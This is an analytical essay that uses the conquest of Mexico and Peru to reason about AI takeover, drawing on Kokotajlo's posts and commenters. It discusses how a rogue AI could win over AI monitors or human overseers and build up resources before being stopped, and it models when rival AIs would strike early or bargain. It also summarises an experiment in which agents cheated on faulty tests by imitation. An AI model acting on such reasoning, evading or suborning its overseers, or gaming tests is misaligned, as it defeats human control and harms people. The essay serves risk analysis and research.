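A simple calculation shows how much weak resistance could matter. Suppose that only numbers count, and that Cortés had *a* = 266 men and Narváez had *b* = 900. Each man who changes sides takes one from the larger force and adds one to the smaller, so the sides become equal when a fraction (*b* − *a*)/2*b* of the larger force defects. That is 317 men, or about 35 per cent. Each man who refuses to fight narrows the gap by one instead of two, so it would take 634 refusals, or about 70 per cent. If the 200 Chinantecs fought for Cortés, only about 24 per cent of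 Narváez's men would have had to defect.

The share of Narváez's men who must defect depends on the disputed size of his army. Not counting the allies, it is about 28 per cent if he had 600 men and 40 per cent if he had 1,400. It stays below half however large the army (*b*) becomes. Sending more men therefore gives less protection than it seems to, if the same offer appeals to all of them.

The offer appealed to them because most had come to Mexico to get rich. According to Martínez Martínez, word of Cortés's treasure ship, supposedly ballasted with gold, drew so many people to the fleet that some in Cuba feared the island would empty. Velázquez could promise these men a share of whatever Narváez seized, while Cortés already had gold to hand out.

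Narváez's men also had weak ties to Governor Velázquez. Cortés claimed that Velázquez had forced some to enlist and threatened others with the loss of their Indian slaves in Cuba. Cortés is a poor witness here, but the quick surrender suggests that few of the men were willing to die for Velázquez. Ayllón's arrest had also given them a reason to doubt that they were on the lawful side. Cortés disabled the ships after the battle, so their loss helps explain why the men stayed with him, but not why so few had fought.

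### Conquest as diplomacy

Kokotajlo drew a general theory from episodes like this in a five-minute talk on 28 June 2020, published as *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*. He called military takeover "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". A conqueror convinces people partly by winning battles and partly by offering a better Schelling point than his rivals, meaning a choice that people settle on because they expect others to do the same. He can start small because each victory brings allies for the next battle, and rivals can become allies with or without a fight. Kokotajlo concluded that an AI might take over in the same gradual way, without "god-like" technology.

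He did not mention Narváez in the talk, but the defection at Cempoala fits the theory well. Once Narváez was a prisoner, each of his men had good reason to expect the others to accept Cortés, and holding out alone would have been pointless.

A commenter called Pongo doubted that conquest makes a conqueror stronger, because a newly conquered region ties down troops and its people are hard to turn into soldiers. Kokotajlo answered that 98 per cent of Cortés's army were native allies, and that Cortés sent such armies against neighbouring peoples as soon as he had beaten the Aztecs. Another commenter objected that these allies came from rival states looking for help against the Aztecs, not from conquered peoples, and that the Spaniards left many local rulers in place. Pongo took this to mean that an invader finds local support early in a war but does not necessarily gain more by conquering more.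 Kokotajlo replied that there would be no empires if territory usually took more resources to hold than it supplied. Pongo then asked why no empire had ever covered the whole world, and Kokotajlo cited distance, language and the difficulty of holding a large group together.

The defection of Narváez's army supports Kokotajlo on the narrower point that a beaten force can strengthen the winner. Cortés did not have to garrison a province to gain these men, who spoke his language and already knew how to fight in a Spanish army. For the same reason, their defection is weak evidence about conquering foreigners. An AI system that gained control of more computers running copies of itself might grow as easily as Cortés's army did at Cempoala, but one that had to govern unwilling people would face more of the difficulties Pongo had in mind.

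### Men, horses and smallpox

Cortés gained men, gunpowder, artillery, food and about 80 horses from Narváez's fleet. The horses may have mattered most. After reading a long nineteenth-century history of the conquest, Kokotajlo ranked them first among the Spaniards' technical advantages, ahead of steel armour and guns. But Cortés still lost Tenochtitlan in June 1520, within weeks of the reinforcements joining him, and many of them died in the retreat.

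The fleet also brought smallpox, which makes it harder to tell what recruitment contributed. There was an epidemic in Cuba when Narváez left, and Martínez Martínez gives it as the reason Velázquez stayed behind. Ayllón reported that most of the people of Cozumel, an island off Yucatán, had died of smallpox caught from Indigenous Cubans travelling with the Spaniards. Bernal Díaz blamed an African man in Narváez's company. Brokmann also traces the Mexican epidemic to the expedition.

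Matthew Barnett's main objection to Kokotajlo's first post on the conquistadors was that disease was the chief cause of the Spanish victories, and that technology and strategy had relatively little to do with them. Kokotajlo replied that disease had not helped Afonso in the Indian Ocean. He added that even if disease had cut Aztec and Inca strength by 90 per cent, a small Spanish force would still have beaten one about 1,000 times its size, instead of 10,000 times. Barnett disagreed, arguing that when 90 per cent of a population dies, its chain of command can collapse, and it loses far more than 90 per cent of its power. Kokotajlo accepted part of the criticism and added disorder and disease to his post as a possible third factor.

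He then published predictions before reading further. He gave 80 per cent odds that he would come to think Cortés had more than a 10 per cent chance of winning without the disease, and he later concluded that he did. He also gave 80 per cent odds that the number of Cortés's allies killed by disease would be within a factor of ten of the number of enemies killed. He marked this as correct too, although the book had no figures. His third prediction, at 60 per cent, was that he would find evidence that disease helped the Spaniards keep control afterwards, and it probably failed. Publishing the predictions first made it harder for him to fool himself, but he judged the results himself, mostly from one old book, and a commenter pointed out that the criteria were vague.

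The historians' dating supports Kokotajlo on one point. Barnett had said that the diseases were already endemic when Cortés arrived, but if they came with Narváez, Cortés had entered Tenochtitlan and seized Moctezuma months earlier. But Kokotajlo overstated Cortés's control when he wrote that Cortés had ruled all Mexico before the epidemic. Cortés held Moctezuma captive, and he lost Tenochtitlan when the city rose against him. By the time he retook it in August 1521, smallpox had spread through the city and killed Moctezuma's successor, Cuitláhuac. Cortés also had many more Indigenous allies by then, and a small fleet on the lake, so comparing his defeat with his later victory cannot show how much was due to disease. The comparison does suggest that Narváez's soldiers alone were not enough.

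### La Gasca and the rebels of Peru

A generation later, the Crown used the same method against a rebel in Peru. Gonzalo Pizarro, a brother of its conqueror, had led the settlers in a revolt against new laws that threatened their control of Indigenous labour. The Crown sent a cleric, Pedro de la Gasca, with almost no troops but with the authority to pardon the rebels and withdraw the laws they hated most.

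La Gasca began with the men guarding the route to Peru. Lorenzo de Aldana, whom Pizarro had sent as an envoy to Spain, met him in Panama. According to William Prescott's *History of the Conquest of Peru*, Aldana was surprised to learn how much the Crown had conceded and reconsidered his position. Pedro de Hinojosa, who commanded Pizarro's fleet, held out longer but eventually handed over the ships and Panama. La Gasca landed in Peru in June 1547 and won over more rebels on the way inland. When the armies met near Cuzco on 9 April 1548, Hinojosa was commanding the royal troops, and several of the men Pizarro most trusted deserted him before the fighting began.

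Pizarro's followers already had land and silver, but as rebels they could lose both and be executed. Only the Crown could make their gains safe. One of Pizarro's captains, Francisco de Carvajal, understood the problem and urged him to make himself king and grant the settlers their estates permanently, but Pizarro hesitated. La Gasca could therefore offer Pizarro's men security that Pizarro could not, just as Cortés had outbid Narváez.

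Talking to a rogue agent's helpers can therefore make sense, but it favours whichever side can make the better offer and be believed. Narváez, whom Velázquez had sent, kept the presents for himself, and his promise of safe passage was hard to trust if he also had orders to hang Cortés. To win back people who were helping a rogue system, an AI developer would need to offer them an amnesty they believed in, and probably some protection for whatever they stood to lose.

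### Could an AI overseer be won over?

A developer who uses one AI system to watch or shut down another is in something like Velázquez's position. The watcher could change sides if it had its own aims and the other system could serve them better than the developer could. A monitor that reads one transcript, gives a score and keeps no memory would be hard to bribe, since it could not collect a reward later. A long-running agent with its own budget and lasting goals would be riskier. Two copies of one model might cooperate without a bribe if they shared a hidden aim.

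Human overseers are closer to Narváez's men, since a rogue system with money could pay them, and one earning large profits for a company could give its managers a reason to leave it running. Much of Cortés's bargaining power came from gold he gathered after breaking with Velázquez, so it matters what an agent can accumulate before anyone tries to stop it. It also matters whether overseers know whose orders count. Ayllón, Narváez and Cortés each claimed to be acting for the king, and an ordinary soldier at Cempoala could hardly have determined whose claim was valid.

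Recent experiments show bad behaviour spreading between AI agents, though by a different route. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. The agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test, which every correct solution failed. They could submit honest work or report the fault, but they were told not to rig the code to pass. Of the agents working alone, 7 per cent cheated, compared with 94 per cent of those who could see a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

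Rejecting a cheat often failed to stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated too. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of whom could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, against 2 per cent for the rest. Warnings from honest agents held cheating to 12 per cent after three rounds, against 30 per cent without them. In smaller teams, though, 82 per cent still cheated after a warning if the system had already accepted the cheat. Models differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

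The agents in these experiments imitated the cheater without being recruited by it. It offered nothing and did not become anyone's leader. When it posted a message endorsing its method, 53 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 54 of 84 when it posted nothing. Narváez's men, by contrast, swore an oath to a new commander and marched to Tenochtitlan with him. Cheating that starts by imitation can still carry over to a new task. Within one conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem, compared with 32 per cent of those that had started with an empty record. The difference largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, and in the networks all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem.

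The AI reviewer is the study's closest equivalent to the force sent to arrest Cortés. It ran on the same model as the agents it judged and still rejected nearly every cheat. But no agent tried to bribe or persuade it, so the study did not test the weakness that Cortés exploited. In addition, all the tasks were programming problems with a single faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. A closer test would let the agent under review bargain with its reviewer and give the reviewer something to gain by agreeing.

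## What does the Spaniards' infighting suggest about rival AI takeovers?

Other conquistadors besides Cortés and Narváez fought their own side. Francisco Pizarro fought a civil war against other Spaniards in the middle of conquering Peru, and Afonso took Malacca against the orders of a Portuguese rival. In his AI Impacts post, under the heading "Being disunited", Kokotajlo said this astonished him. The conquerors had split the local peoples into factions, allied with some against others, and won. He asked why no ambitious local ruler had done the same to them.

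He thought the conquistadors' skill in diplomacy and strategy was part of the answer, but that other things mattered more. Though disunited, they were presumably "united in the ways that mattered". He expected AIs to coordinate well too, and thought they could conquer the world "even while competing fiercely with each other". If he is right, having many competing AI systems is a poor safeguard against a takeover.

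But Kokotajlo did not specify which ways mattered, so his answer explains very little, since one can say the same of any divided group that wins.

### The man who trusted the balance of power

The post linked to a comment in which Kokotajlo argued that groups that can coordinate keep surprising groups that are less able to. A tiger pounces on the smallest of a band of hunter-gatherers and can't understand why the others risk their lives to attack it. Hunter-gatherers plunder a village and don't expect thousands of farmers to spend years preparing a punitive expedition. The European powers fought each other constantly, yet divided up much of the world more or less peacefully.

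Kokotajlo then imagined a Native American who reasons that the laws keeping the peace among European nations will protect his people too, if they register as a nation, sign treaties and rely on the balance of power. He called him a "Hansonian prophet", after the economist Robin Hanson, who has argued that the laws AIs need among themselves could also protect humans. Kokotajlo wrote that the prophet would have been "disastrously wrong". He expected advanced AIs to behave much as the Europeans did, even if the AIs had different designs, goals and owners and their users had told them to compete. They might fight furiously and still exclude humans from any deal they reached.

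Another commenter pointed out that these groups had coordinated against weaker ones without making peace among themselves. Kokotajlo, who was much less sure about this, speculated that AI wars might consist mostly of manoeuvres, propaganda and hacking, and that the loser would give up once clearly beaten and keep a smaller influence over the future.

### Who was exploiting whom?

Muki, a commenter on the 2020 post, suggested that the Spaniards held together because they were few and alike. Cortés could easily find discontented subjects in a large empire, but local rulers had no obvious way to approach individual Spaniards and learn who might change sides. Another commenter wondered whether language mattered, since Cortés relied on one interpreter, Doña Marina (La Malinche). Anyone plotting with his men might have had to go through her.

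Kokotajlo replied that there were plenty of chances to set the Spaniards against each other. At various times some of them were cut off, captive or fighting other Spaniards. The events of 1520 support him. According to Bernal Díaz, the three men who deserted to Narváez knew enough of the Mexica language to interpret for Moctezuma's envoys, so Narváez and Moctezuma could communicate without Marina.

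A third commenter, ryan_b, proposed that the exploitation was mutual, and that Cortés's allies had found a new way to defeat Tenochtitlan but happened to lose the power struggle that followed. The allies gained a lot in the meantime. According to Noticonquista (2020), a Mexican history project, the people of Cempoala, Chalco and Cholula no longer had to pay tribute to the Mexica. The Tlaxcalans had broken out of a decades-long encirclement, and their attacks on Mexica strongholds in the second half of 1520 made them the dominant power in the valley of Puebla.

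Local rulers did exploit the newcomers, but mostly against rival local rulers, which resolves part of the puzzle. Kokotajlo still wanted to know why the Tlaxcalans did not fear being next. Muki thought so small a group of outsiders would not have seemed a long-term threat. Kokotajlo answered that anyone fearsome enough to be a good ally should also look like a dangerous enemy. But the Tlaxcalans already had a dangerous enemy in the Mexica, so a risky ally may still have been their best choice.

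### Moctezuma's chance

Moctezuma came closest to using one Spanish force against another. Bernal Díaz says Moctezuma learned of Narváez's fleet three days before Cortés did, and secretly sent Narváez gold and food. Narváez replied that Cortés and his men were thieves who had left Spain without the emperor's knowledge, and that he had come to free Moctezuma and punish them. Cortés noticed that Moctezuma was unusually cheerful. Moctezuma finally showed him a painting of the ships and said Cortés could now go home in them.

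Narváez's message also threatened Cortés's standing with everyone else. The collapsing house of cards in the title of Navarrete Linares's *El castillo de naipes de Hernán Cortés se derrumba* is Cortés's claim to speak for the king of Spain. Cortés had relied on that claim to make alliances and attack cities. Narváez was now telling people that Cortés was a traitor, and that Velázquez only wanted to trade and would take the Spaniards away. Brokmann writes that the news made Cortés's Indigenous allies waver. The ruler of Cempoala took shelter in Narváez's quarters on the night of the battle and was wounded there.

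Historians disagree about what Moctezuma wanted. In *The Narváez Expedition*, Fitch (2004) argues that he saw a new hope of getting rid of the Spaniards and played the two sides against each other. The historian Fernando Cervantes similarly thinks Moctezuma used his advance knowledge to get Cortés out of the city, according to Mexico News Daily's *Historian's book strives to better understand Mexico's Spanish invaders*.

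Molina Villeta (2024), in *Rendición, convivencia y muerte en Tenochtitlán*, argues instead that Moctezuma had chosen an alliance with Cortés and kept to it. On this view, Moctezuma knew he could kill the Spaniards in his city but expected thousands more to follow, and he found Cortés easier to deal with than men like Narváez. Part of the evidence is Cortés's 1526 declaration that Moctezuma had taken no part in the revolt, although in 1520 Cortés had angrily accused him of conniving with Narváez. Molina Villeta also relies on petitions from Moctezuma's descendants, who described him as a loyal servant of the Crown but had a strong motive to do so, because they were asking the Crown for money and property.

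Gifts to Narváez would make sense under either theory. A ruler who did not know which Spaniard would win had good reason to stay on good terms with both, and no record of Moctezuma's own reasoning survives. Either way, Narváez would have been a dangerous liberator. He had carried out the massacre at Caonao in Cuba. Brokmann writes that his men killed hundreds of people there who had come peacefully to bring them food.

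Narváez's offer also shows that he and Cortés did not yet agree on what mattered most to Moctezuma, which was whether to free him. Bernal Díaz says Cortés wrote to Narváez begging him not to free the ruler, because a general rising would destroy both their armies. Narváez read the letter aloud to his officers and made fun of it. Cortés saw their common interest, but Narváez would not act on it. Cortés's victory reunited the Spaniards by allowing Narváez's men to join him.

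### The massacre at Toxcatl

When Cortés left for the coast, he put Pedro de Alvarado in charge of a small garrison in Tenochtitlan. On 22 May 1520, five days before the battle at Cempoala, Alvarado's men attacked a crowd celebrating the festival of Toxcatl in the courtyard of the main temple. They blocked the exits and killed unarmed dancers, musicians and spectators. The chronicler Francisco López de Gómara wrote that more than 600 nobles were there, and that some said more than a thousand.

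Sources disagree even about the events leading up to the festival. Magaloni (2020), in *La matanza de Toxcatl, visiones indígenas de la Conquista*, writes that the Mexica asked Alvarado's permission to hold it, and he agreed. In the Florentine Codex, a sixteenth-century work in Nahuatl and Spanish, the Spaniards order the ceremony. Gaillemin (2020), in *Remembering the Toxcatl Massacre*, contrasts the codex with the Spanish claim that the festival was cover for a rebellion. The codex's history of the conquest opens with a picture of the massacre, to present the attack as unprovoked.

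The city rose against the garrison. According to López de Gómara (in Fitch 2004, *López de Gómara on Mexica Rebellion*), Cortés later asked his men why, and some of them blamed Narváez's message. Others said the Mexica had planned to expel the Spaniards since the ships arrived, or wanted to free Moctezuma or recover their gold. López de Gómara thought the massacre was the main cause. Narváez's arrival also contributed by drawing Cortés and most of his experienced men away. Bernal Díaz heard in Tlaxcala that the Mexica kept up their attacks while they believed the Spaniards were fighting each other, and stopped when they learned that Cortés had won.

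Cortés re-entered the city in late June with his enlarged army. According to the Mexica account in The American Yawp's *An Aztec account of the Spanish attack*, the Mexica let him return in peace and attacked the next day. Moctezuma died soon after. Most Spanish writers said his own people had stoned him, while several Indigenous accounts blamed the Spaniards. Cortés's force then tried to slip away at night, and more than 800 Spaniards and about 2,000 Tlaxcalans died in the attempt. Spaniards remember it as *La Noche Triste*, the Night of Sorrows, though Magaloni thinks this is a poor name for a Mexica victory.

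The Spaniards' rivalry therefore gave the Mexica an opening, and they nearly used it. They drove Cortés out, and Cervantes believes they could have finished off the survivors, after which most Spaniards would have gone home. But Cortés had defeated Narváez about a month earlier, so no Spanish enemy of his was left in Mexico to help them. The Spaniards had been divided for only a few weeks, but Tlaxcala had been at war with the Mexica for decades and still was. It took in what was left of Cortés's army.

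This helps explain Kokotajlo's phrase. Cortés's men and Narváez's men spoke the same language, nominally served the same king and shared a hope of plunder, so they could stop fighting and march together within days. The Tlaxcalans and the Mexica had no comparable way to settle their quarrel, even with a foreign army between them. If rival AIs could reconcile as quickly as the Spaniards, humans would have little time to exploit a split.

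### Striking before a rival does

Alvarado told Cortés that informants had warned him of an attack after the festival, so he had struck first. Bernal Díaz accepted this explanation, while other writers suspected that Alvarado wanted the dancers' gold. If Alvarado was telling the truth, fear led him to start the war he was trying to prevent, with only a small garrison to fight it.

*Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors*, a LessWrong post from around January 2024, applies this kind of fear to AI and argues that worry about rivals can push an agent to strike early. A simple model shows how that could happen. Suppose an AI has a probability *q* of taking over if it acts now, and a higher probability *Q* if it waits and no rival acts first. If it waits, a rival acts first with probability *r*, and the AI can then no longer take over. If the AI counts all failures as equally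 bad, acting now is better when *q* > (1 − *r*)*Q*.

With *q* at 30 per cent and *Q* at 60 per cent, the AI should wait unless the chance that a rival acts first is above one half. One rival with a 10 per cent chance of acting first would not be enough reason to act now, but seven such rivals acting independently would be, because the chance that at least one of them acts first is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52 per cent.

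More competition can therefore produce earlier but weaker attempts. In this example, seven out of ten early strikes fail. A failed attempt could warn people in time to prevent a stronger one, though it could do great damage first, as Alvarado's did.

The model leaves out several reasons to wait. An AI that would keep a comfortable position without a takeover has more to lose if it tries one and fails. An AI that strikes first also risks uniting everyone it has frightened against it. Above all, the model assumes that one winner takes everything and that the rivals cannot agree to share.

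### Why rivals might make a deal

War destroys things that both sides want, so there is usually some division that both would prefer to fighting. The political scientist James Fearon gave the best-known version of this argument in 1995. Suppose the prize is worth 1, side A would win a war with probability *p*, and fighting would cause losses of *a* to A and *b* to B, whoever wins. A should accept any share above *p* − *a*, and B should accept any deal that gives A less than *p* + *b*. If *p* is 0.7 and each side's losses are 0.1, any deal giving A between 0.6 and 0.8 is better for both than war. This holds even if the two sides have different values or unequal strength.

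Fearon asked why wars happen anyway. One reason is that the sides may disagree about who would win. Cortés first sent Narváez gold and the message that there was plenty for everyone, but Narváez had far more men and, as Fitch tells it, apparently thought he could have Mexico for himself. Suppose Narváez put his chances of winning at 90 per cent, Cortés put his own at 50, and each expected fighting to set him back by the equivalent of 10 per cent of the prize. Narváez would then have demanded at least 80 per cent of the prize and Cortés at least 40. Those shares add up to 120 per cent, so no deal could have satisfied both.

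The other main obstacle is distrust. A side that expects to be weaker later may fight now because it doubts that the other side will keep its word once it has the advantage. Neither captain had given the other much reason to trust him.

AIs might do better on both counts. They could run simulations of a conflict and agree on the odds, inspect each other's code, or jointly build a successor that served them both. This is speculative, and the same problem would return if an AI could fake what it showed a rival. But if these methods worked, rival AIs would have less reason to fight each other, and humans would lose the kind of opening that the Mexica had in 1520.

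### Would the deal include humans?

Peace between two AIs isn't necessarily good for anyone else. In the bargaining model, the least a party will accept depends on what it could get by fighting. If humans had almost no chance of winning, the least they would accept would be close to zero. The AIs could then avoid war with each other, and even with humans, while leaving humans very little. The argument supports expecting peace more than it supports expecting a fair division.

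Humans would have more leverage if the AIs were closely matched. Suppose one AI has 45 per cent of the power that matters in a conflict, another has 40, and humans have 15. Any two of them together can beat the third, so both AIs have a reason to seek human support. Once the leading AI reaches 55 per cent, it no longer needs that support. The two AIs could also combine against humans at the start, which is the outcome Kokotajlo feared.

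Such bargains have sometimes protected a weaker party. Siam, now Thailand, lay between British and French colonies, and in 1896 the two powers agreed to keep their armies out of its central region. Each preferred a buffer to a shared border. Siam lost outlying territory to both but kept its independence, so Kokotajlo's prophet would have been right there. Humans might be similarly useful to rival AIs while humans ran the power stations and chip factories the AIs depended on.

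AIs could stop needing human help. Tlaxcala's help was essential to Cortés in 1520, and Tlaxcala kept its own Indigenous government under Spanish rule. But Kokotajlo notes that the Spaniards later broke treaties with their allies and took control of the whole region. People who consume much and supply little that their rulers need are in a weak position, as landlords were after communist revolutions. A promise made while AIs still needed human workers would be much more reliable if humans kept some way to enforce it afterwards.

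Hanson hoped that AIs would respect human property because violating humans' legal rights would endanger the AIs' own claims. The Spanish case is discouraging here too. The Crown made Cortés governor even though he had made war on the Indians without the required royal licence. The people who could have enforced that requirement were profiting from his breach of it.

Humans would be more secure if at least one of the AIs cared what happened to them, or reliably served people who did. That AI would demand something for humans as part of its own share, and would have a reason to keep demanding it after humans were no longer useful. This would work only while that AI was strong enough to make the others bargain with it.
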